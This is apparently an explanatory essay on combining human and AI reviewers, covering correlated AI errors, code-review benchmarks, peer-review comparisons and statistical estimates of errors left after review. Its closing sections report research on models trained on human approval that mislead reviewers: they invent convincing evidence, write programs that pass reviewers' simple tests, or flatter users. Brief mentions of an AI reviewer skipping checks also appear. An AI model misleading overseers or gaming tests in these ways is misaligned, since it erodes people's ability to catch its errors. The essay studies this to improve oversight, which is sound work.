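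| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed after a clear scan, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The last row of the table corresponds to 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse on this measure, and it did. The difference in the catch rate is less likely to be chance, but it comes mostly from extra cancers found at screening. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it. Even if 93 cancers had appeared later in each group, the AI group's catch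 rate would have been 78%. Some of the 76 extra cancers might have caused no symptoms for years, or ever, and two years of follow-up is too short to show how many.

MASAI tested the AI system's marks together with sending the riskiest scans to a second radiologist, so its results can't separate the two effects. It also didn't test AI as a separate reviewer, because the radiologists could see the marks while they read the scans.

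### AI critics

In 2024, OpenAI tried similar support for checking AI output with CriticGPT, a model that pointed out bugs in code. According to the summary in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), people did better with CriticGPT's help than without it, but no better than CriticGPT did alone.

Later models rival experts on some material. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five collections of worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts had confirmed each solution or identified its errors. The AI models had to decide whether a solution was flawed and, in most of the tests, identify the error. One set of test items consists entirely of arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify its bug.

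The extended version, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), reports that leading models matched or exceeded conservative estimates of expert performance on most of the collections. For medicine, the researchers compared the models with a human clinician. For two other collections, they estimated expert performance indirectly, by giving OpenAI's o3 model both the correct and the flawed solutions and measuring how often it agreed with the solutions' authors about where the first error was. This measures how clearly an error can be located, so it is weaker evidence that the models match experts.

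### Eight AI systems and 265 security flaws

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested current AI systems on harder material. Its benchmark, SecPRBench, contains 265 real changes to nine widely used programs, including the Firefox browser and the encryption software OpenSSL. All but a few of the changes introduced a security flaw that the project's developers accepted at the time and repaired in 2025 or 2026. For most of the changes, the researchers confirmed this by running an input that did not trigger the flaw before the change, triggered it afterward, and no longer triggered it once the flaw was repaired.

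Each AI system received the change, the developer's description of it and the program's source code, but no description of the flaw. It could report any number of problems. Another AI model judged the reports and counted one as a catch only if it explained what caused the flaw.

Grok 4.6, from xAI, found the most flaws, at 78.1%. OpenAI's GPT-6 sol found 76.2%, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 found 74.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0%. The differences between these four could be due to chance. The other four systems found between 32.5% and 59.2%. The leaders' results are impressive because every flaw had got past whatever checks the project used at the time.

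Combining the systems helped much less than it would have if they had been independent. The last column of the table shows how many independent reviewers, each as good as Grok 4.6, it would take to catch the same share of the errors.

| Reviewers | Flaws caught | Expected if misses were independent | Equivalent number of independent Groks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | – | 1 |
| Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 | 89.8% | 98.7% | 1.5 |
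| Those three and Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.9% | 99.7% | 1.6 |
| All eight | 91.3% | 99.98% | 1.6 |

To find how many flaws all eight systems should miss if their misses were independent, multiply their miss rates:

0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253 × 0.260 × 0.408 × 0.442 × 0.445 × 0.675 = 0.000185

For 265 flaws, that is about 0.05, so the most likely number is zero. In fact, all eight systems missed 23 flaws, or 8.7%.

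These eight systems differ in skill, so the effective number of reviewers is based on the geometric mean of their miss rates, which is 34%. It comes to ln 0.087 / ln 0.34, or about 2.3. This is higher than the 1.6 in the table because the typical system is weaker than Grok.

A second system from the same developer can be almost redundant. GPT-5.6 sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 sol, caught 56% of the flaws alone, but it caught only four (6%) of the 63 flaws that GPT-6 sol missed.

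Extra systems also create extra work. Together, the top three systems reported about ten problems per change. The other five reported about ten more per change, or some 2,700 in total, many of them presumably duplicates. They found four known flaws that the top three had missed. The test can't show how many of the other reports were false alarms, because a change may contain real problems besides the one the researchers knew about.

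### Why all eight missed the same flaws

Yang and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the 23 shared misses, but their results can't distinguish between them. The flaws may be hard to find, the systems may have learned from the same data, the judge may have made the same mistake about several reports, or the grading criteria may have been too demanding.

The judge was Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the eight reviewers. A second AI judge agreed with it on 96.9% of the reports. The researchers also checked 50 verdicts by hand and supported Opus in all 25 cases where the two judges had agreed, and in 21 of the 25 where they had not. Most of the grades therefore seem sound, but any faulty grading would be concentrated in the 23 shared misses, because the judge will reject every correct report of a flaw if the reference explanation is wrong or too narrow. The researchers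 did not check every reference explanation by hand.

Even a fair number of such grading mistakes would not change the conclusion. If ten of the 23 were grading mistakes and all eight systems had found those flaws, the effective number would rise only from 2.3 to 2.5.

Difficulty probably explains much of the overlap, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The systems caught 73% of flaws in how programs handle memory but only 51% of logic errors, which account for 13 of the 23 shared misses. They also caught 70% of flaws whose cause involved one file, but only 38% of those whose cause was spread over five or more.

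In 68% of misses, the system reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different fault. One change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a reference to memory that it would later release. All eight systems reported a problem in the right file. Four described a memory leak, which is a different problem, and the GPT systems described a logic error. GLM 5.3's report was so close to the real flaw that the two AI judges disagreed about whether to count it.

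A wrong diagnosis could still lead a person to the flaw, but a report in the right file is weaker evidence that the system noticed the flaw than it may seem. The file was nearly always part of the change the system had been asked to review, and after the flaw was repaired, about 75% of reviews still reported something in one of the same files.

An AI system could find some of the 23 flaws. The researchers also ran Claude Opus 5.5 with Defending Code, Anthropic's set of tools and instructions for security review. On the 260 changes this set-up completed, the catch rate rose from 73.8% to 81.5%, at about ten times the cost. It found six of the 22 shared misses it examined, but each of those six reports listed at least 14 problems for somebody to check. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 sol's catch rate from 55.8% to 47.5%, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Organisers therefore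 need to test the exact set-up they will use, not just the model.

### Panels of AI judges

AI systems' mistakes also overlap when they only have to vote. Kohli's nine AI judges, which were worth about two independent votes, labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each pair was the most common one among 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%.

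Choosing models from different companies lowered the correlation between their errors only slightly, from about 0.44 for two models from the same company to 0.39. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so a unanimous verdict from AI reviewers is weaker evidence than it appears.

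Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth between four and six independent votes, but this comparison favours the people because their most common answer was correct by definition, so most of them could never share a mistake. The result for the models doesn't depend on that definition. The nine models were again worth about two votes in another test, where they had to choose the better of two replies and the correct choice was fixed in advance. All nine date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models.

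More complex ways of combining the votes may help a little. The reliable methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would achieve. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, are more optimistic, because the pattern of agreement among judges can itself be informative. Suppose each judge approves half of the sound items and half of the faulty ones, so that no single vote is informative. If nearly all the judges vote the same way on each faulty item but split on each sound one, an organiser can still tell the two kinds apart by how closely the judges agree.

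Balasubramanian and colleagues found that a method that accounts for such patterns did better than standard ones on three sets of real judgements. The method could improve a panel that votes on whether each item is acceptable, but it can't help with errors like the 23 in SecPRBench that no reviewer described.

### AI and human reviews of the same papers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared AI reviewers with human referees on the same papers. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own referees, and the rest came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, each limited to five per paper. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant and whether it came with enough evidence.

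On average, 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests, compared with 48% for the best-rated referee of each paper and 36% for the lowest-rated. The other two models were about level with the best referee. The limit of five may have helped the models, since referees often list small points as well as large ones. But between 14% and 18% of the models' criticisms were incorrect or unclear, compared with 8% for the best referee.

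The AI reviews resembled each other far more than the human ones did. If you pick one criticism from each of two AI reviews of the same paper, there is a 21% chance that they make the same point. The chance is 3% for two human reviews and 5% for one AI and one human review. These percentages exaggerate the contrast because the AI reviews contained about four criticisms each and the human ones nearly nine, which gave each human criticism more possible matches in another human review. On average, an AI criticism had about 0.9 matches in another AI review, and a human criticism had about 0.3 in another human review. By this rough calculation, the AI reviews overlapped about three times as much as the human ones, rather than seven times.

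A single AI reviewer made 27% of the points that a referee had made, about the same as another referee would (26%). The three AI reviewers together made 46%, but would have made 61% if they had been independent. By the formula for the effective number, they were equivalent to two independent reviewers.

About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of these were correct, although the scientists rated them as highly significant slightly less often than the others. Kim and colleagues conclude that replacing all the human referees with AI reviewers would reduce the variety of a panel's criticisms, but that replacing only one would barely affect it.

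The scientists' comments suggest how people and AI could divide the work. They most often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and methods and for reading the code submitted with a paper. One model flagged that a paper's equations and code didn't make clear which version of a method the authors had used. The scientist who graded this criticism was impressed and admitted that they don't usually check code because it takes too long.

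The most common complaint was that the AI reviewers lacked knowledge of what was normal in a field. One model criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis, although researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, are not expected to publish that detail. The models also reported things as missing that were in the paper, including a correction that had its own equation and took up eight lines of text.

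### When people see the AI's answer

Shi and colleagues measured whether people and AI fail on the same items, which the studies of code and scientific papers don't show. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether a robot's plan was dangerous or whether an AI model was lying. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the group's verdict. The researchers chose tasks that were difficult for AI models.

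Working without help, the groups were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78.0%. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

The lower correlation is encouraging, but some of it may come from lucky guesses. Several of the tasks offered only two answers, so a person who guesses will be right on about half of the questions that the AI gets wrong. The participants were crowd workers from the research recruitment site Prolific, not experts in the subjects. Experts would probably guess less and correct more of the AI's mistakes, but they might also share more of its assumptions.

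Other groups answered the same questions with help from AI. In one version, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high.

| | Questions the AI got wrong: groups right without help | Questions the AI got wrong: groups right with help | Change on questions the AI got right |
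|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Parts filled in by Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7% with Sonnet's help and to 64.5% with Gemini's. But the people became much less useful as a check on the AI. The share of all questions on which they could have corrected Sonnet fell from 12.7% without help to about 7% with its suggestions.

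Offering alternatives did not prevent this. On questions about whether a model was lying, Sonnet's first choice was sometimes wrong while another of its suggestions was right. People who picked one of the suggestions chose the correct one in only 11% of these cases, although the display did not show which answer Sonnet preferred. The version with Gemini often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself.

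The comparison is observational. The researchers recruited the groups in separate rounds and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But both kinds of help had a similar effect, and that effect fits the earlier experiments on automation bias, in which wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists.

Shi and colleagues also tried to combine the answers automatically, for example by choosing whichever side was more confident. They tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best rule for each, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better side alone, because neither side's confidence was a good enough guide to which was right.

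### Whether a mixed panel is worthwhile

The correlations give a rough idea of what a mixed panel could gain. Suppose every reviewer, human or AI, catches 40% of errors. At a correlation of 0.41, a person and an AI system would together catch 54%. At 0.60, two AI systems would catch 50%. Both figures are well below the 64% that two independent reviewers would catch, and the mixed pair would catch only about four more errors in every 100 than the AI pair. Still, adding an AI system to a single human reviewer would catch 14 more errors in every 100 without using any more of an expert's reading time.

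The largest expense of using an AI reviewer is usually paying people to check its reports. In the earlier example of an organisation that reviews safety analyses, three people together missed 37% of the errors. If an analysis contains ten errors, they miss 3.7 on average, and each missed error costs $3,000. If an AI reviewer then reports ten problems and each costs $100 to check, the checking costs $1,000, and the reviewer must catch about 9% of the remaining errors to pay for itself. GPT-5.6 sol caught 6% of the flaws that GPT-6 sol had missed, so it would not pay for itself if it did no better on the errors that the people missed.

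The strongest objection to mixed panels is that their advantage depends on people continuing to think for themselves. An organisation that gives its experts an AI review to work from may get faster reports with similar overall accuracy and not notice that the experts have stopped catching the AI's mistakes. A mixed panel can also reject correct reports from the AI, as when the arbitrators in London overruled an AI system on 93 women who had cancer.

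It is also uncertain whether these findings apply to work written by AI, since SecPRBench used material from open-source projects and Kim and colleagues used papers by scientists. If an AI system writes a proof that depends on a misconception, an AI reviewer with similar training may well share it. Choosing an AI reviewer from a different company is sensible, but Kohli's correlations suggest that it would help only slightly. Including a human reviewer is therefore more important when the work comes from an AI system.

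### Arranging a mixed panel

Human reviewers should report the problems they find before they see the AI's report, and they shouldn't withdraw a problem later just because the AI didn't mention it. If the work is too difficult to review without help, AI can supply evidence instead of a verdict. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results without the model's conclusion.

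The organiser can choose AI reviewers the same way as human ones, by adding whichever catches the most planted errors that the rest of the panel missed. In SecPRBench, using more than three systems added almost nothing, so money for a fourth may be better spent on an expert or on a more thorough search by the best system.

Experts' time is most valuable where AI reviewers share weaknesses. In software, that means finding errors in logic, especially ones that involve several files. In science, it includes judging whether a method is acceptable in its field. AI reviewers can do more of the work that people tend to skip, such as reading all the code or comparing the figures in different sections. At least one person should still read the whole document, because nobody knows in advance what an AI system will miss.

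Whoever checks the AI's reports should examine the place it points to as well as the problem it describes. If the AI reports a memory leak that isn't there, the same lines may contain a different error. When a report lists many problems, it makes sense to start at the top, because in SecPRBench the first problem listed was the right one in about 75% of the catches where the judge's notes made the order clear.

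The instructions to an AI reviewer should not suggest that the work is probably fine, because the reviewer may then skip checks. In a small experiment, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had one AI model check nine figures in short business briefs that another had drafted. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures than when it was told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none.

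## Estimating how many errors remain after review

An organiser can estimate how many errors the reviewers missed from how much their findings overlap or from the share of planted errors they caught. If they found nothing, the amount of work they checked still puts an upper limit on the error rate. The overlap method is the easiest to use, but it usually gives too low an estimate. When researchers tested it on software documents with known errors, no version of it was satisfactory with fewer than four reviewers.

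### Estimating from overlap

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch carry a mark. This method, capture–recapture, also works for errors if two reviewers read the same document separately. Suppose the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. The 15 errors would then be half of the total, so the document contains about 30:

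estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the reviewers found 25 different errors, so about five remain.

With small counts this formula is unreliable, and if the reviewers have no errors in common, it requires dividing by zero. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, recommend a correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

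estimated total = (20 + 1) × (15 + 1) / (10 + 1) − 1 = 29.5

The correction hardly matters here, but it would lower the estimate from 12 to nine if one reviewer had found four errors and the other three, with one in common. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer to give a range. For the larger example, the standard formula gives a plausible total of up to about 36, so between zero and 11 errors could remain.

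Before calculating the estimate, the organiser has to remove false alarms and decide which reports describe the same error. If the organiser failed to recognise two of the ten matches, the estimated total would rise from 30 to 37.5.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

The estimate leaves out errors that neither reviewer can detect. If the document also contained 15 such errors, the reviewers would submit the same lists and the estimate would still be 30, but 20 errors would remain instead of five.

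Differences in difficulty have a similar effect. Suppose there are 100 errors in the earlier example, where each reviewer catches 90% of the easy half and 10% of the hard half. Two reviewers would each find 50, with 41 in common, for an estimated total of 61. Together they would have found 59 different errors, so the estimate would be that two remain, when 41 actually do.

The Dutch screening figures show how large the mistake can be. If the two radiologists were equally good, each found 616 cancers, including 534 that both found. The estimated total is then 711, only 13 more than the 698 they found between them. In fact, both had missed 168. Even if most of the cancers that appeared between screenings were not visible on the earlier scan, both still missed about 45. A large overlap can therefore mean either that the reviewers found nearly everything or that they missed the same things.

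The estimate can also be too high if reviewers look for different things. In the earlier example of a report with 60 statistical errors and 40 chemical ones, the statistician would find 52 errors and the chemist 36, with about eight in common. The formula would give a total of 240 instead of 100. Estimating each type separately would give the correct totals of 60 and 40, but the overlaps are so small that a real result could easily be far off.

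With three or more reviewers, the organiser can use a method called the jackknife, which allows for differences in difficulty. It is based on how many errors the panel would have lost without one of its members. In the earlier test with 100 planted errors, three reviewers found 63, of which 24 were each found by only one person. Leaving out one reviewer would therefore lose eight errors on average. For a panel of k reviewers, the simplest version of the jackknife is

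estimated total = errors found + (k − 1) / k × errors found by only one reviewer

The jackknife estimate is 63 + 2/3 × 24 = 79 errors. A method that assumes all errors are equally hard to find would give 68. The jackknife is closer to the true total of 100, but it still leaves out 21 of the 37 errors that remain.

### Tests on software documents

Stephen Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs introduced capture–recapture to software inspection in 1992. They didn't know how many errors their documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said yes. This was weak evidence, because inspectors who miss an error have no reason to object to an estimate that leaves it out.

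*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared the estimates with known totals. It used eight sets of inspections of requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Each document contained 15 to 29 known errors that its writers had made naturally, and six to eight professionals at a NASA centre read it separately. The researchers then calculated estimates for every possible group of two or more inspectors.

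The estimates were usually too low. With three inspectors, the jackknife's median error was −27%, and no method met the researchers' standard of a median error within 20% and no extreme results. Some methods were closer on average but occasionally far too high, and one estimate from three inspectors was 15 times the known total. Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife for four or more inspectors. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, an earlier analysis of the same inspections by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, put the median error between 5% and 16% for methods that allow for some errors being harder to find than others. The known totals may have left out errors that nobody found. If so, the estimates were further below the truth than they seemed.

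El-Emam and Laitenberger were more optimistic about using two inspectors. They simulated inspections of a document with 30 errors and tested whether Chapman's formula could help a company decide whether to inspect it again. In one simulation, all the errors were easy, and each inspector had a 45% chance of catching each one. The median estimate was 3% too low. When 20 of the errors were hard, with a 5% chance of being caught, the median estimate was 57% too low.

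The inspectors in that second simulation together found only about 30% of the errors. If the company wanted to find at least 57%, it should have ordered another inspection, but the formula led to that decision only 20% of the time. El-Emam and Laitenberger acknowledge that decisions based on the formula were often less than 70% accurate, but they still recommend it because it generally did better than never inspecting again, which they describe as the usual practice.

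Correcting the estimates based on experience can help. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the basic method gives too low a figure, and improved the estimate by filtering the errors first. One filter separates errors that many inspectors found from those that few found. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reviewed the field and found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but concluded that capture-recapture needed more testing in practice.

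### Scaling up from planted errors

In 1972 the computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed planting errors in a program before testing it. If a panel catches 12 of 20 planted errors, its catch rate is 60%. If it also finds 18 natural errors, and these are as hard to catch as the planted ones, the estimated number of natural errors is 18 / 0.6 = 30, of which 12 remain.

Planting errors has an advantage over capture–recapture because it measures the catch rate of the whole panel. If every reviewer misses the same planted error, the estimate of remaining errors rises. But the method can't account for kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

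Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Briand and colleagues cite John Musa and his co-authors, who held that this makes the method inaccurate for software. Suppose the panel catches 60% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones. The 18 natural errors it found would then be 40% of 45, so 27 would remain instead of the estimated 12. Planting real mistakes, as described earlier, reduces this bias. If planted errors are harder to catch than natural ones, the estimate will be too high.

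An estimate based on 20 planted errors is also imprecise. If a panel catches 12 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which would leave between 5 and 29 natural errors undetected.

### When reviewers find nothing

Suppose a reviewer checks 300 AI outputs, chosen at random from a much larger number, and finds no errors. Let p be the share of outputs that contain an error and s the reviewer's catch rate. The chance that any one output contains an error and the reviewer catches it is p × s. The chance that this happens in none of n outputs is

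(1 − p × s)^n

To find the highest error rate that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set the expression equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small values ln(1 − p × s) is close to −p × s. Therefore n × p × s is about 3, and

highest plausible error rate = 3 / (n × s)

If a perfect reviewer checks 300 outputs and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 3 / 300, or 1%. For a reviewer who catches 40% of errors, the limit is 3 / (300 × 0.4), or 2.5%. If the true rate were above 2.5%, that reviewer would have found at least one error more than 95% of the time. To lower the limit to 1%, the same reviewer would have to check 750 outputs without finding an error.

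The catch rate is uncertain. If the 40% comes from a test in which the reviewer caught eight of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be as low as 22%, which would raise the limit to about 4.6%.

An organiser who mainly wants to know the error rate should give each reviewer different outputs. If the three reviewers from the earlier test all read the same 300 outputs, together they would catch 63% of the errors, and finding none would put an upper limit of 1.6% on the error rate. If each read a different 300 and they found none, the limit would be 0.8%. Having them all read the same outputs is better when the aim is to remove errors from those outputs.

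Vets use similar reasoning to decide whether a cattle population is free of an infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, describe the task as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". Vets usually assume no false positives, because someone investigates every positive result. An organiser can make the same assumption only if someone checks every reported error. Meletis and colleagues also warn that infection rates differ between farms and between groups of animals. AI errors can also be concentrated in certain kinds of cases, so 300 summaries of routine cases would provide little evidence about unusual ones.

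The rule of 3 / (n × s) is less useful for a single proof. The organiser can instead start with how often similar proofs turn out to be wrong. Suppose 30% contain a fatal error and the panel has a 63% chance of catching it. Of every 100 proofs, 70 are sound and about 11 are faulty but pass review, so a proof that passes has a 14% chance of being wrong.

### Deciding whether to stop

An organisation can use the following procedure to decide whether to stop reviewing a long document or a large batch of outputs.

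1. Before the review, decide how many errors can remain, with a stricter limit for dangerous ones. Setting the limit afterwards makes it tempting to accept whatever the panel achieved.

2. Plant errors of each important kind, and have at least four people review the work separately. Confirm their reports, merge duplicates and set the planted errors aside.

3. Estimate how many natural errors remain, using both the planted errors and the jackknife. If the two disagree, use the higher figure unless there is a clear reason why it is too high, such as reviewers who were looking for different things.

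4. For any dangerous kind of error that the panel did not find, work out how many it could have missed. If the panel catches a share s of such errors independently, it will miss all N of them with probability (1 − s)^N. Take the largest N for which this is at least 5%. For a random sample from a batch, use 3 / (n × s) instead.

5. Hold another round if any of these figures is above its limit. Reopen the review if someone later finds a serious error that the panel missed.

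Suppose an organisation will accept up to five remaining errors in a safety analysis, with no more than one that could cause an injury. It plants 20 errors, ten of them dangerous, and four reviewers catch 12, including six of the dangerous ones. They also find 18 natural errors, none dangerous, six of which were each found by only one reviewer. By the jackknife estimate, 4.5 natural errors remain, which is within the limit, but the 60% catch rate for planted errors implies that 12 remain. The panel could also have missed three dangerous natural errors, since if three were present, the chance of missing them all would be 0.4³, or 6%. The organisation should run another round of review because 12 remaining errors, or three dangerous ones, would exceed its limits.

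The gap between 4.5 and 12 suggests that the reviewers are missing the same errors, so the organisation should look for people with a different background. If both estimates had been high and the reviewers' findings had overlapped little, more people like the first four would probably have helped. The new reviewers should receive the original, uncorrected copy so that the organiser can compare their findings with the first panel's.

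Suppose two new reviewers bring the total to 17 of the 20 planted errors, including nine of the ten dangerous ones, and to 25 natural errors, still none dangerous. Only one reviewer found each of five of these natural errors. The estimate of natural errors remaining is now 4.4 based on the planted errors and 4.2 based on the jackknife, and the panel could have missed one dangerous error, so the organisation can stop. However, a panel that catches 17 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate as low as 64%, which would leave 14 natural errors undetected. If that would be unacceptable, the organisation needs to plant many more than 20 errors at the start.

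## When the work exceeds the reviewers' ability

A larger panel of similar reviewers will catch little more when the work is so hard that hardly any expert can see its errors, or when developers have trained the AI system on reviewers' approval, which tends to leave the errors that reviewers overlook. In either case, the organiser has to give reviewers something easier to check. For example, software can verify a proof, so that experts only need to confirm that it proves the right statement.

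### Errors that almost nobody can see

If each reviewer has a 1% chance of catching an error and their misses are statistically independent, a panel needs 299 people to catch 95% of such errors. Many specialised fields don't have that many experts. If each reviewer also independently reports 1% of sound steps as errors, the panel will flag 95% of sound steps, so its reports won't help distinguish real errors from sound work.

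A 1% catch rate can arise in different ways. Perhaps one expert in 100 knows about an exception to a theorem and would always notice when a proof ignores it. A random panel of 299 would then have a 95% chance of including someone who knows, but looking for that person directly would take much less work. Or perhaps every expert can see the same 1% of errors and none of the rest, like cancers that don't show on a scan. In that case 299 reviewers would catch 1% of the errors, the same as one reviewer would.

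Planting errors doesn't help much at such low catch rates. A reviewer who catches 1% of errors has a 37% chance of catching none in a test with 100. A score of zero is compatible with any catch rate from zero to about 3%, so the panel might need 99 people, or no number might be enough. Tests also can't include errors that no one is able to recognize.

*FindTheFlaws* describes sandwiching, a method for studying part of the problem. Researchers choose an AI system that does better than unassisted non-experts but worse than experts, and ask the non-experts to supervise it. The experts then judge how well the non-experts did. This can show whether a supervision technique helps people supervise work beyond their own ability, but only where experts can still recognise the errors.

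In some fields, experts' own answers are becoming an unreliable reference standard. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got 49 right. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

When a system is more accurate than its reviewers, most of their objections will be mistaken. Suppose an AI system solves 98% of 1,000 problems, and an expert working separately solves 90%. If their mistakes are independent, the expert will be right on 18 of the 20 problems that the system gets wrong, and wrong on 98 of the 980 it gets right. The system is wrong in only about one in six of these disagreements. Always siding with the expert would reduce accuracy from 98% to 90%.

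The expert can still help if someone compares the two solutions line by line, because people can often recognise an error once they know where it is. The physics test suggests this is possible for problems with a definite answer. Those problems were also within experts' ability, since a typical one would take a leading physicist about a day or less.

### Errors that survive because reviewers approve them

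In the earlier example of 100 errors, half are easy (a 90% catch rate) and half are hard (10%). The first reviewer catches 45 of the easy errors and five of the hard ones, and the author corrects them. Of the 50 errors left, five are easy and 45 are hard. A second reviewer with the same abilities would catch 4.5 of each, or nine in total, so the average catch rate falls from 50% to 18%. Once those nine are corrected, a third such reviewer would catch 11% of the remaining errors.

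The reviewers are as good as before, but the remaining errors are harder to catch. An organiser who measured progress by the number of reports would see an 82% fall, from 50 to nine, even though the number of errors had only halved.

For a single document this isn't a problem, because each round still removes errors. Training an AI system on reviewers' verdicts is riskier. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If people object to 90% of one type of error and 10% of another, the training discourages the first type much more strongly, and the second may make up most of the errors in the model's later answers. The second type could even become more common than before,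 because people rate a convincing wrong answer as highly as a right one.

Reviewers' tastes have already influenced products in this way. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs. It also recounts how OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

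Training can also make an organiser's tests out of date. If the planted errors come from a log of the system's old mistakes, most may be of a type that training has since removed, which would make the measured catch rate too high. The organiser can add errors found in other ways, such as when a program failed in use. It also helps to have some reviewers whose verdicts the developers never use for training, since the system will have had less opportunity to adapt to what those reviewers overlook.

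### An experiment with misled reviewers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model to win human approval makes its errors harder to catch. They used two models that were small for the time, one that answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. For the first, they tried two reward models, one imitating people's judgements of such answers and the other imitating chatbot users' general preferences. They rewarded the second for programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on simple tests.

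The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers about stories, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The reviewers didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training. Their approval rate was 6 to 14 percentage points higher for answers from after training, although the share of correct answers barely changed.

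| Task | Wrong answers caught before training | Wrong answers caught after training | Independent reviewers needed for 95%, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on similar judgements | 59% | 35% | 4 and 7 |
| Stories, reward based on general preferences | 53% | 30% | 4 and 9 |
| Programs | 70% | 52% | 3 and 5 |

These catch rates cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the type of question can't explain the fall. The reviewers also tried at least as hard, spending slightly longer on the later programs and writing slightly more tests. But the faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers wrote. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

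When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this experiment, they found serious problems with it. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the software had cut each story from several thousand tokens, or word fragments, to fewer than 500 during training. In about 87% of cases, the shortened story didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the story at all. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could improve its score only by making its answers sound correct.

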